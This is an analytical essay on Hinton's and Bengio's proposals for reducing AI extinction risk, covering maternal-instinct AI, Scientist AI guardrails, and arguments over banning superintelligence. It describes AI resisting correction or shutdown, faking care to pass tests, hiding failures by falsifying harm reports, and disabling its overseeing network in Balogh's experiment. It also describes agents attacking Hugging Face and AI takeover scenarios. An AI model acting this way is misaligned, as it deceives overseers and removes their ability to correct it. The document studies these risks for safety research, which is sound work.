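Bengio had a more practical objection. He told the Associated Press in 2023 that he largely shared Hinton's concerns but that Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person", and he worried that simply saying "We're doomed" wouldn't help. Hinton did suggest paying for research, so this criticism seems unfair.

The lack of a known solution can be an excellent reason to pay for research, even if success is unlikely. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent, and a research programme has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a method that would halve it. On average, the programme would lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $1.7 trillion to Americans alone.

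The calculation assumes that a method may exist. If none does, research can still help by showing this in time, but only if governments then prevent anyone from building the machines.

### Why he doesn't simply oppose building it

Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent and doesn't know how to make superintelligence safe. He appears to be in the position of an engineer who isn't sure that any steel will hold up a bridge, and whose only safe advice is not to build it. Not building superintelligence is the one remedy that doesn't require anyone to find out how to make it safe.

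He accepts part of this argument. In 2023 he said that stopping AI development might be rational, though he thought it naive to expect competing companies and countries to do it. BetaKit reports that he has since called for a ban on developing superintelligence. But he also wrote in May 2023 that people should continue to develop AI while putting comparable resources into safety. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that in September 2026 he compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. These views are consistent if he wants to ban superintelligence and regulate weaker AI, but then somebody has to decide which systems the ban covers.

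At Starmus he gave a different reason for continuing. He often compares AI to a tiger cub that will grow up to be dangerous, and he said that getting rid of it is not an option because AI offers too many benefits. Benefits can justify some risk, but the ones Hinton expects probably don't justify this much. In Jones's model, people who are fairly averse to risk should accept a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction only if AI also makes their lives far longer, for example by raising life expectancy to 200 years. Hinton expects radical new drugs and much better cancer treatment, but he can't easily appeal to far longer lives, because he doesn't seem to want them. He told the Las Vegas conference where he proposed maternal instincts that he was against people living forever, and asked whether anyone wanted a world run by white men aged 200.

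A better defence is that a halt needs a solution too, although a political one. Hinton doesn't claim to have that either. But if governments try to stop development and fail, people will probably be about as safe as before, whereas a failed attempt to align a superintelligence could kill everyone.

### AI as a mother

Hinton's argument for maternal instincts runs as follows:

1. A smart AI agent will develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control.
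2. People cannot keep such an agent submissive once it is much more intelligent than they are. It could control them as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets.
3. We know of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother.
4. Developers should therefore make AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby.

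A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own code, so the care would also have to last. Hinton answered at Starmus that a mother may want to sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. His reasoning about subgoals is similar. A system has a reason to resist any change to its goal, because it would no longer pursue that goal afterward.

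If he is right, an AI that cared about people would keep caring, but one with a slightly mistaken idea of what is good for them would resist correction just as firmly. Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants partly because "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in TechCentral.ie, 2026), which makes it very important to get the AI mother right the first time.

Hinton also said in 2025 only that "most of them" would want to keep the instinct. If there are twenty superintelligent systems and each independently has a 99 percent chance of continuing to care, the chance that at least one stops caring is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. Hinton's reply, given in Toronto, is that caring AIs would protect us from rogue ones. In Bengio's formula, he hopes to lower C and raise D, the chance that defences hold. But he has himself said of cyberattacks that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while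 a defender has to succeed every time.

Even complete success in building an AI mother might not leave people in charge. A baby has some control over its mother, since it can get her out of bed, but she decides what it eats and where it lives. Ma reports that Hinton told the Atlantic a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". An AI mother could therefore keep everybody alive and still take over. The 10 to 20 percent chance that Hinton gave on CBS in 2025 was for a takeover.

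Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs the AI company World Labs, objects to giving up control in this way. She called Hinton's proposal "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. On a panel with him in August 2026, she criticised "doomerism" and said that AI, like every tool, is a double-edged sword. If AI remains a tool, her approach may be enough, because its owners need only use it responsibly. But she did not explain how they should deal with a machine smarter than they are that resists their instructions, which is the case that worries Hinton.

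Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and now heads the alignment company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than instil human values in it. An AI much more powerful than people would need a reason to keep collaborating with them, so Shear's approach may also depend on something like care.

### Better training data and less competition

At a conference in New York in May 2026, Hinton suggested where care might come from. He thinks making a good AI is more like bringing up a child than like engineering. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he asked whether you would teach your child to read using the diaries of serial killers. Developers should choose a model's training data just as thoughtfully from the beginning.

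This is the most practical part of his proposal, because developers already select their training data. But removing bad examples may not be enough. Balogh describes research by Cloud and colleagues in which a model trained on another model's output acquired one of its traits, even when the output was only number sequences with no reference to the trait. This happened only when the two models shared a base model or had been matched in behaviour. A developer who used a model to generate training data could therefore remove every murderer's diary and still pass on a bad disposition.

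Hinton also thinks competition may produce the wrong kind of AI. He traces human tribalism to millions of years of conflict between bands of chimps, which made our ancestors loyal to their own group and extremely nasty to others. He fears companies racing to make the smartest AI will create beings that aren't nice to us. He said that if he cared about the future of humanity more than his stock options, he would try many different approaches in the hope of developing better beings.

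Training AI systems to cooperate would not be enough to make them kind to people. OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach goals together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves into teams, called themselves a "collective", and in some cases made sacrifices for the group. Like Hinton's chimps, they cooperated with one another while attacking outsiders.

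### Why critics call the proposal vague

Training a model to care requires an objective, which is a score that rises as the model becomes more caring, and a test of whether the training has worked. Hinton has supplied neither. His critics mostly make this point by attacking the comparison with mothers.

Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that developers could instil a maternal instinct "in a measurable way", or that such an instinct exists at all. Many women don't bond with their babies immediately, and research suggests that the bond often develops over time. TechCentral.ie argues that people use the mother metaphor because they have no satisfying engineering answer to the problem of control. It also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who points out that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry and physiology. Researchers quoted in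 Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agree with Thagard but think biology is only part of the problem, because a machine's simulated emotion is "strategic and unreasonable".

These objections apply more to the proposal's name than to its content. Hinton wants AI that cares about people more than itself, and it doesn't matter whether hormones produce that behaviour. He also mentioned that mothers face social pressure to look after their babies, so he wasn't relying on instinct alone. If many mothers learn to love their babies gradually, that supports his case a little, because neural networks also learn.

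The analogy also has a bigger biological problem. Evolution favoured maternal care over millions of years because mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. Nothing similar favours AI that cares about people, and Hinton himself thinks commercial competition works against it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denies that developers are creating beings. According to Lichtenberg, he calls language models "interactive fiction" trained to predict what real beings would say. If Marcus is right, talking about a model's instincts is misleading. But a program that only imitates an agent can still break into a company, so people would need it to behave as if it cared about them.

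That behaviour would be hard to test for, because a machine that recognised the test and pretended to care about people would get the same result as one that did care. At Starmus, Hinton called this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests.

Building maternal instincts into AI could in principle remove much of the risk of extinction, and the research would cost little compared with that benefit. But officials couldn't require it today, because nobody could tell whether a company had complied.

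### Teaching a small network to care

Some technical researchers think AI could learn something like care. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", told CNN in August 2026 that developers need to instil morals in AI because current models are amoral. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked in artificial neural networks for patterns like those of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same. Wyrick concluded that such patterns support cooperation. But agents can cooperate without caring about people, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

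Balogh, a researcher at Semmelweis University in Hungary, has tested Hinton's proposal more directly. His experiment uses a tiny simulated world where people sometimes ask for water. An AI agent, which he calls the child, has two steps to bring it. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to replace it first. The child can also earn a reward by doing a task of its own. A second network, the mother, blocks harmful actions while the child is learning and is then removed.

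Balogh first shows that care doesn't appear by itself. If nothing in the child's objective depends on what happens to the thirsty person, swapping the labels for harm and help doesn't change what it learns. He then shows that punishing harm isn't always enough. If the child gets a reward of 3 for bringing clean water and a penalty of 1,000 for causing harm, it still prefers harm once the reward for its own task exceeds 1,003. A fixed penalty works only if there is a known limit on how much the child can gain in other ways.

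Balogh's solution keeps the judgement of harm separate from the child's reward. One part of the network scores each possible action by how it will affect the other person, now and later. A veto then removes the unacceptable actions before the child chooses, so a larger reward can't lead it to choose a harmful one. Balogh tested the final networks in this world and in a second where the danger was a harmful word, and they caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

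An earlier test as a whole failed the criteria Balogh had set before running it, partly because some harm was unavoidable and he had set the limit too low. One of its five runs also caused avoidable harm, because the child had learned to judge only the immediate effects of an action.

Balogh's experiment partly addresses the charge of vagueness because it has a training objective and a test of success, at least for a world with water and a few thirsty people. It also shows how easily the wrong measure can fail. When the child learned from reports of harm and could falsify them, it hid its failures. Recorded harm fell to zero, while real harm was 22 times the unavoidable level. A child that learned from the person's actual condition did not hide its failures.

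But people had to define harm and describe every relevant situation in advance, which they couldn't do for the real world. Balogh also did not test a child more capable than its mother, the case that matters most for superintelligence. When he gave the child a switch to turn off the mother, the child used it once the reward for caring fell below about 82 percent of the reward for its own task.

The results also depend on a veto that the child cannot alter. Hinton proposed maternal instincts because he expects superintelligent machines to get around human controls. He needs the machine to choose to keep caring, and Balogh says he has no general result on whether it would. The experiment supports Hinton's claim that developers can separate capability from care, but it does not test his more important claim.

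### What "toast" implies about his estimate

Hinton told the Telegraph in October 2026 that developers should make AI systems "so they really care about us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). Slovenske novice's *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja* reports that he went on to say that if we don't do this, we're toast.

This is hard to reconcile with his lower estimates. In Toronto he said that he "optimistically" put the risk of extinction below 15 percent. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence within thirty years, and that it kills everyone unless it cares about people. If the total risk is 15 percent, the chance that it doesn't care is 0.15 / 0.8, or about 19 percent. Hinton would then have to think that developers have about an 81 percent chance of solving the problem, although he said a few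 weeks later that "nobody's putting much effort into that".

Hinton may not have meant "toast" so literally. If an uncaring superintelligence had only a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, the same 15 percent risk of extinction would imply that developers have about a 62 percent chance of success. That is still optimistic for a problem with no known method. His personal estimate of a 50 percent risk of extinction fits the remark better. Under the original assumptions, it implies that developers have about a 37 percent chance of making a superintelligence that cares.

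## Bengio's technical answer and its scale

Bengio accepts Hinton's argument that a capable AI agent will probably try to survive and gain control, whatever goal its developers give it. But while Hinton wants to make the agent care about people, Bengio wants to build an AI that has no goals of its own and isn't an agent. He calls the design Scientist AI, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal, to develop it.

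### Intelligence without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, goals and a way to act on the world. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the system's output to probabilities.

Bengio and his coauthors think current training methods can produce goals that nobody intended. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well and may encourage the subgoals that worry Hinton.

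Bengio would train Scientist AI differently. The details have changed since 2025, but the design works roughly like this:

1. Developers collect much the same text that they would use for a chatbot, but label most of it as a record of what somebody said. "The Earth is flat" becomes "someone wrote that the Earth is flat". They label as facts only such things as measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running a program.
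2. The system proposes explanations for these records. A claim may be true, or its author may be mistaken or lying. "The claim is true" is always one of the candidates, so the system has to estimate how likely it is.
3. It gives each explanation a weight, which is higher if the explanation is simple and fits the data well.
4. When someone asks a question, it combines the predictions of the competing explanations into one probability.

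Suppose an AI agent in a laboratory proposes mixing two chemicals. One theory, with a weight of 70 percent, gives a 1 percent chance of an explosion. A rival theory, with a weight of 30 percent, gives a 40 percent chance. A system that used only the leading theory would report 1 percent. Scientist AI would report 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 40, or 12.7 percent. If the laboratory had set a limit of 5 percent, Scientist AI would block the experiment.

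Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A system rewarded for correct forecasts might learn to favor self-fulfilling ones. Bengio therefore wants to train Scientist AI on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. It would also keep no memory between questions, and users could ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

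### A guardrail first, then a researcher

The system's first job would be to check the actions of other companies' AI agents. This is easier than making an agent safe, because the checker only has to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. But according to the 2025 paper, the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Otherwise the agent might find a harmful plan that the checker doesn't understand.

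Later, the system could help scientists by suggesting the experiments most likely to show which of several theories is right, and people would carry them out. Bengio and his co-authors also hope it could help researchers work out how to build superintelligence safely.

His plans have since become more ambitious. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Bengio said the next step after the guardrail was to build an agent from the same predictor. Developers would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal safely, and choose the agent's actions based on those estimates.

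In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had warned of a very similar arrangement, in which someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers. Bengio now believes that a modified form of training can give such an agent the same guarantees as the predictor, but the proof he published in June 2026 covers only the predictor.

### What the proof shows

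Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system by accident. Their main result is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group, when possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. C_bad is the most that training could multiply that share. If the share is one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a hundred million, the limit would be 10 percent.

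The proof is therefore reassuring only if both numbers are small. The argument that R_shell is small concerns disasters that take many coordinated steps. A predictor would let one through only if it repeatedly underestimated the danger in a consistent way, and random errors would rarely cause that. The argument that C_bad is small is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous ones. Both arguments are plausible, but neither measures how small these numbers are.

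The 2025 paper had a simpler argument against hidden goals. The system prefers short explanations, and each extra bit needed to describe an explanation halves its initial weight. An explanation that needed ten more bits to include a secret agenda would start with 1/1,024 of the weight of the same explanation without one. This helps only if the agenda makes the explanation longer. Bengio and his co-authors said the problem needed more research.

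The 2026 proof also has stated limits. It doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor, agents built on top of one, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the training data contain too little about a new kind of weapon, an honest system could still underestimate the danger. Bengio and his colleagues also haven't finished the algorithm for labelling the data, which is the first step of the design.

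### How much of the risk it could remove

In Bengio's four-part formula, Scientist AI mainly lowers C, the chance that someone makes a system autonomous and dangerously misaligned. As a guardrail, it could also lower B, the chance of misuse, by refusing to help with a biological weapon. It might raise D, the chance that defences hold, by helping to detect attacks. But an owner who wanted to cause harm could remove the guardrail.

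We can estimate Scientist AI's effect using the values that reproduced Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20 percent: 50 percent for A, 55 percent each for B and C, and 50 percent for D. If Scientist AI reduced C to zero, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.5, or about 14 percent. If it also halved the chance of misuse and the chance that defences fail, the risk would fall to about 3.4 percent. That would be a great achievement, but Bengio has said that even 1 percent is too much.

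C would fall to zero only if every developer used a safe design. Suppose ten developers are equally likely to lose control of a system, and five of them adopt Scientist AI. If it works perfectly for those five and changes nothing else, the total risk falls only from 20 percent to about 17 percent. Some people might also build an independent machine on purpose. Bengio told Wiblin that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could tell it to "fend for yourself".

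A reader of the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a similar problem. The reader argued that some developers wouldn't ask Scientist AI about their plans for superintelligence, and that others would go ahead even if it warned of an 88.5 percent chance of killing everyone, because they feared more reckless rivals. Bengio largely agrees that technology is not enough. The 2025 paper also called for laws and treaties, and in the interview he proposed that countries agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate one another.

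By April 2026, Bengio thought a small group using AI to establish a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than developers accidentally losing control of AI. If he is right, his technical work addresses the less likely danger. But he gave this work as a reason for the change in his view, because he now sees a way to prevent accidental loss of control.

### LawZero's money and staff

LawZero began with 15 staff and about $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Its donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports. A Gates Foundation grant later raised the total above $35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates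 Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide much more, up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million), for research staff, computing equipment and an office in Berlin. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

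LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, could see the staff growing to 100 within a year and well over 300 later.

These sums are easy to justify. At $10 million per life, the original $30 million would break even if it prevented three expected deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by less than one in 100 million would prevent that many among 340 million Americans.

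### Why 0.004 percent is not a verdict on Bengio

The launch funding was roughly 0.004 percent of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. The new government money, even if it all arrives, is about 0.03 percent of that amount. Someone might conclude that Bengio doesn't believe in a 20 percent risk, since he is answering it with such a small project.

This is a mistake, because Bengio doesn't control those companies' budgets. A man who fears that a river will flood his town may spend every weekend filling sandbags while the council spends almost nothing on a flood wall, and we can't judge how worried he is from the council's budget. We should compare what Bengio does with what one person could do.

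By that standard, Bengio's response is close to proportionate. He told Wiblin that, apart from policy work, he spends basically all his time on Scientist AI. He changed his research subject late in a very successful career, founded an organisation and persuaded two governments to fund it. He could hardly do much more himself, though he could still be working on the wrong project.

The small sums do matter when we judge society's response. Canada's economy produces roughly C$3 trillion a year, so its C$150 million is about 0.005 percent of one year's output. Under Jones's cautious formula, even a 1 percent risk of extinction would justify spending 1.8 percent of GDP every year. LawZero isn't the only safety work Canada supports, and no single laboratory should receive a country's whole safety budget. But Canada would have to fund several hundred projects of this size every year to reach Jones's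 figure.

### Too late, too expensive and too uncertain

Wiblin put three objections to Bengio: Scientist AI might arrive too late, cost too much to match the leading companies' systems, or lose its guarantees in practice.

Bengio admits that he may run out of time, but he says LawZero can help before it finishes the whole design. Its researchers can adapt an existing model as a guardrail while they train a new one from scratch. He also argues that it would be irrational not to try when the stakes are so high, even without a guarantee of success.

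That is a good reason to pay for the research. Suppose the design has a 50 percent chance of working, then a 30 percent chance of being ready in time, and then a 30 percent chance of being used by every important developer. The chance of complete success is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 4.5 percent. If success would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 14 percent, the project lowers the risk by an average of just under 0.3 percentage points. Even if only a tenth of those catastrophes would kill everyone, this reduction is worth nearly $1 trillion to Americans. But with a 4.5 percent chance of success, the project can't be our main protection.

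Bengio says that LawZero can reuse most of the methods and data behind today's models, and that a finished system need not cost more than an ordinary one. It might also be more capable, because a system that models cause and effect should cope better with unfamiliar situations. He was less hopeful in 2023, when he said in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”* that safe AI might be slower and more expensive.

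LawZero can't afford to train even an ordinary leading model, which would take billions of dollars. The whole Canadian and German commitment would cover about a week of Anthropic's spending on compute for its own work in early 2026. A guardrail has to be as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero can't avoid this cost by staying small. It will need either a rich partner or a large company that adopts its method.

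Wiblin asked why companies weren't already investing in the idea if it would give them better models. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small improvements to what they already had. He has since published the mathematics, which removes the first of those reasons.

An AI that only gives advice could also have a disadvantage that tests of knowledge would miss. Another reader on the forum compared an army whose AI advises soldiers where to aim with one whose AI fires the gun itself. The second army would probably win even if both AIs were equally intelligent. The same could happen in business, and this may be why Bengio now wants to build an agent too.

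Bengio invites critics of the guarantees to examine the conditions of the proof and decide whether they accept them. This is a fair answer for a system that LawZero trains from scratch, but adapting an existing model, the quickest way to produce a guardrail, loses the mathematical guarantees. He can therefore offer a guardrail without a proof fairly soon, but a system with one will take much more time and money. He has not shown that he can deliver the guaranteed system before companies build dangerous agents.

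### Whether his optimism rests on results

In autumn 2023, Bengio told Obsolete that researchers didn't have "the inkling of a way" to make such machines convincingly safe. By April 2026, he saw a path to avoiding accidental loss of control. When Wiblin asked why he had become so much more optimistic in the previous six months, Bengio mostly credited some eight months of mathematical work, which had turned his intuitions into precise conditions for safety.

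This is more than a plan, because a proof can reveal that an idea is inconsistent or needs an impossible assumption, but it is not yet evidence that the system works. The most useful experiment, which Bengio described in the interview as a task for LawZero, would be to train small models by his method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same amount of data. If his models were more honest and just as capable, he would have a much stronger reason for optimism.

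Having something to do may also have improved his mood. He told Wiblin that deciding to act saved him from anxiety. He also said he had ignored the dangers of AI for years partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. He has the same reason to think well of Scientist AI. This is a reason to give more weight to experiments than to his confidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

His optimism also covers only one danger. He gave no new estimate of the total risk, and he remains alarmed about what companies are doing now. In autumn 2026, he wanted them to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

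### Bengio and Hinton compared

Hinton's and Bengio's best-known estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are similar, but Bengio's technical proposal is more developed. It has a training objective, which Hinton's maternal AI lacks, as well as a way of labelling data and a proof with stated assumptions. Bengio also has a laboratory working on all three.

An official can do more with Bengio's proposal. Canada and Germany could fund it and later ask LawZero whether its small models are more honest than ordinary ones. They couldn't yet require companies to use it, because nobody has built a full version.

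Because Bengio has stated his assumptions, he and his critics can find out which of them are false. But being specific doesn't make his idea more likely to work. Hinton at least assumes that companies will build powerful agents, whereas Bengio's original design is safest if they don't.

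## Whether the numbers call for stopping

The surest way to avoid losing control of a superintelligence is not to build one, and Hinton and Bengio have both called for a ban on superintelligence. But they have since signed a much milder proposal as well, and Hinton has repeatedly argued against stopping AI. Critics who say the two men ask for too little often mean that anyone who believes in a 10 or 20 percent risk should demand a halt.

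### What each man has asked for

In March 2023, Bengio signed the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't agree to one quickly. They did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general.

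Hinton did not sign. He called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and told CNN that if the United States stopped developing AI, "China wouldn't", as Daniel reports.

That autumn Bengio went further on a narrower point, telling Obsolete that it should be a crime, like human cloning, to build machines that are superior to us and follow their own wishes. Such a law would still allow very capable machines that don't follow wishes of their own, which fits his later plan for an AI without its own goals.

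In October 2025 both men signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories set two conditions for lifting it:

- broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably
- strong public buy-in.

This was a large change for Hinton, who had dismissed a six-month pause and now supported a ban with no end date, although only on superintelligence. The condition about public support also deals with the objection that a company has no right to take this risk on everybody's behalf. But the statement named nobody to judge whether the conditions had been met or to enforce the ban.

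Hinton repeated the demand in September 2026, when he told The Times that governments should ban the development of superintelligence, according to Kommersant's *«Крестный отец» ИИ считает его способным уничтожить человечество*. His comments accompanied a British bill that the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced under the ten-minute rule, which gets a subject discussed but rarely produces a law. Dnes.bg's *Кръстникът на ИИ отново предупреждава* reports that the bill would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and require the government to monitor and restrict systems that might lead to it and to seek an international ban.

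On 16 September Hinton briefed US senators behind closed doors, then told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act. Eight days later he told the Atlantic that the point of regulation is "not to stop people developing things", according to Ma. On a podcast on 6 October he said that AI would not stop, because its benefits and the money behind it are too great. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that he also thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare. Tom's Guide reports, however, that he told CNN it would be foolish to keep building such systems before anyone knows how people can live alongside them.

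Even if Hinton wants to ban only superintelligence, companies may build it by improving their existing systems, and a regulator enforcing the ban would at some point have to stop development. His short timetable also counts against relying on regulation alone. A new agency that took two years to set up might start too late, and a temporary halt is the obvious way to gain that time.

Bengio has been more consistent. In November 2026 he told CBS News there was "urgency in stopping this", meaning the advance towards more and more capable systems that nobody is sure how to control. He thought this was most urgent for the computing power that companies use to train their next models. He left open how the slowdown should work and what rules it would need, and said nobody would slow down until people understood the danger.

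### The paper on an intelligence explosion

In late September 2026, Hinton and Bengio published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with 20 co-authors (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research needed to build better AI systems. Each improvement gives a company a larger and faster automated workforce, which produces the next improvement sooner.

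Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a number, r. Once AI has taken over all the research, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. The data are limited, though, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the explosion altogether.

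Chan and colleagues give no probability of catastrophe and do not call for a halt. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, prepare ways to steer and limit an explosion in AI capabilities, and get society ready for one. Their proposals include independent auditors inside the companies and limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They also suggest developing options to pause particular research workloads and tools to verify future agreements on the pace of progress. They present most of these as measures that policymakers "should consider". GovAI, the research centre where Chan works, is blunter in its summary of the same title, calling for "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth".

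The paper asks governments to develop ways to slow or stop AI development, but not to use them yet. This is sensible, since nobody can verify an agreement with tools that don't exist. But the authors also warn that governments may lose the chance to act once an explosion begins. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. That would leave governments less than two years to prepare, and the authors do not say what evidence should lead governments to act.

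Hinton and Bengio may want stronger measures than the paper proposes. A paper with 22 authors contains what all of them would accept, and their co-authors included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who might not have signed a call to close their own laboratories.

### The argument that 5 percent is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify "shutting down the entire field of AI immediately". They believe the true risk is much higher, but their argument doesn't depend on that. Even Hinton's lowest estimate, 10 percent, is twice the risk they say would justify a shutdown.

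They do not spell out the calculation, but we can reconstruct one. A 5 percent risk of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive now. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth $500,000 to each American, or nearly six years of GDP per person. That figure is very rough for a risk this large, but the loss is enormous by any estimate.

The argument is weakest in covering the "entire field", because a program that looks for tumours in X-rays is not going to seize power. Suppose a ban on superintelligence and on the largest new training runs removed nine-tenths of a 5 percent risk. Closing the rest of the field would remove the remaining half a percentage point, but it would also end every other use of AI. Removing that half-point would still be worth $50,000 per American, so the narrower ban is better only if people would lose more than that by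 giving up ordinary AI, which they probably would over several decades. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that nobody knows exactly which systems are safe, and that is a good reason to set the ban's limits cautiously.

Under Bengio's formula, a halt would have to be long to reduce the risk much. It would lower A, the chance that people learn within ten years how to build cheap superhuman AI, which was 50 percent in the calculation behind his 2023 estimate. Suppose that chance is spread evenly, at five percentage points a year. A pause that delayed everything by six months would then lower A to 47.5 percent and the total risk from 20 percent to 19. Much of that one percentage point of risk would only move to the year after the ten-year period, unless researchers used the pause to make AI safer.

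The pause that Bengio signed in 2023 was therefore far too small for his own estimate, as Yudkowsky complained at the time. Lowering A alone would bring the risk down to 1 percent only if A fell to 2.5 percent, which would require a ban that almost everybody obeyed for the whole ten years. The 2025 prohibition could achieve this because it would continue until its conditions were met. If it held, it would be sufficient by Bengio's standard. We can't say the same of research quotas, drug-style approval or Scientist AI.

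### The cures a halt would delay

People may oppose a halt to AI development because they think it would sacrifice too many benefits or because they think it would never happen. Only the first objection challenges the claim that a halt is proportionate to the risk. Hinton has raised both objections. When he wrote in 2023 that AI's possible benefits were so great that people should continue to develop it, he was saying that stopping would be a mistake even if everyone agreed to it.

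Medical benefits are the most likely to justify that view. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths on the day it arrived. About 62 million people die each year, so each year of delay would lose about 62 million lives. A 10 percent risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. A halt that removed the whole risk would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lasted less than about 13 years. With a 20 percent risk, the limit would be about 26 years.

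These limits fall to about four years at a 10 percent risk and nine years at 20 percent in Bostrom's simple model, which gives the average person a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year instead of the actual 0.8 percent or so. On either calculation, a permanent ban would eventually cause more deaths than it prevented, but only if superintelligence ended death and nothing else could. A halt that left the risk unchanged would do only harm.

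This is a serious argument against stopping for ever, but a much weaker one against the prohibition that Hinton and Bengio endorsed, which would cover only superintelligence and would end when its conditions were met. Researchers could still use existing AI to look for drugs. Ma notes Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped to discover an enzyme system with properties similar to those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. If the company is right, some of the medical benefits can come before superintelligence.

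Bengio similarly told CBS News that most computing power now goes into training future machines, when people could be using the present ones to benefit society. Moving chips from training to medical research would slow the race and might bring some cures sooner.

### Whether rivals would carry on

Hinton's remark about China is the most common argument against a pause. JD Vance, the US vice president, gave a version of it in 2025, when an interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

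The argument against stopping alone is strong. Suppose that American and Chinese developers each account for half of a 10 percent risk. If only the Americans stop, about 5 percent remains, and they may also end up living under a rival's AI. An American could reasonably decide that this is worse than racing. If both countries stop, nearly all of the risk disappears and neither country falls behind. Vance's worry is a reason to doubt that he could get such a deal, but it isn't a reason to reject one.

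Whether Hinton could get a joint halt depends partly on what each government believes about the risk. If both thought it was negligible, each would want to win the race. If both believed there was a 10 percent chance that the winner's own machines would kill everybody, winning would be worth much less, and each might agree to stop if it could be sure the other would too. Hinton's warnings could therefore make a joint halt more realistic if leaders believe them.

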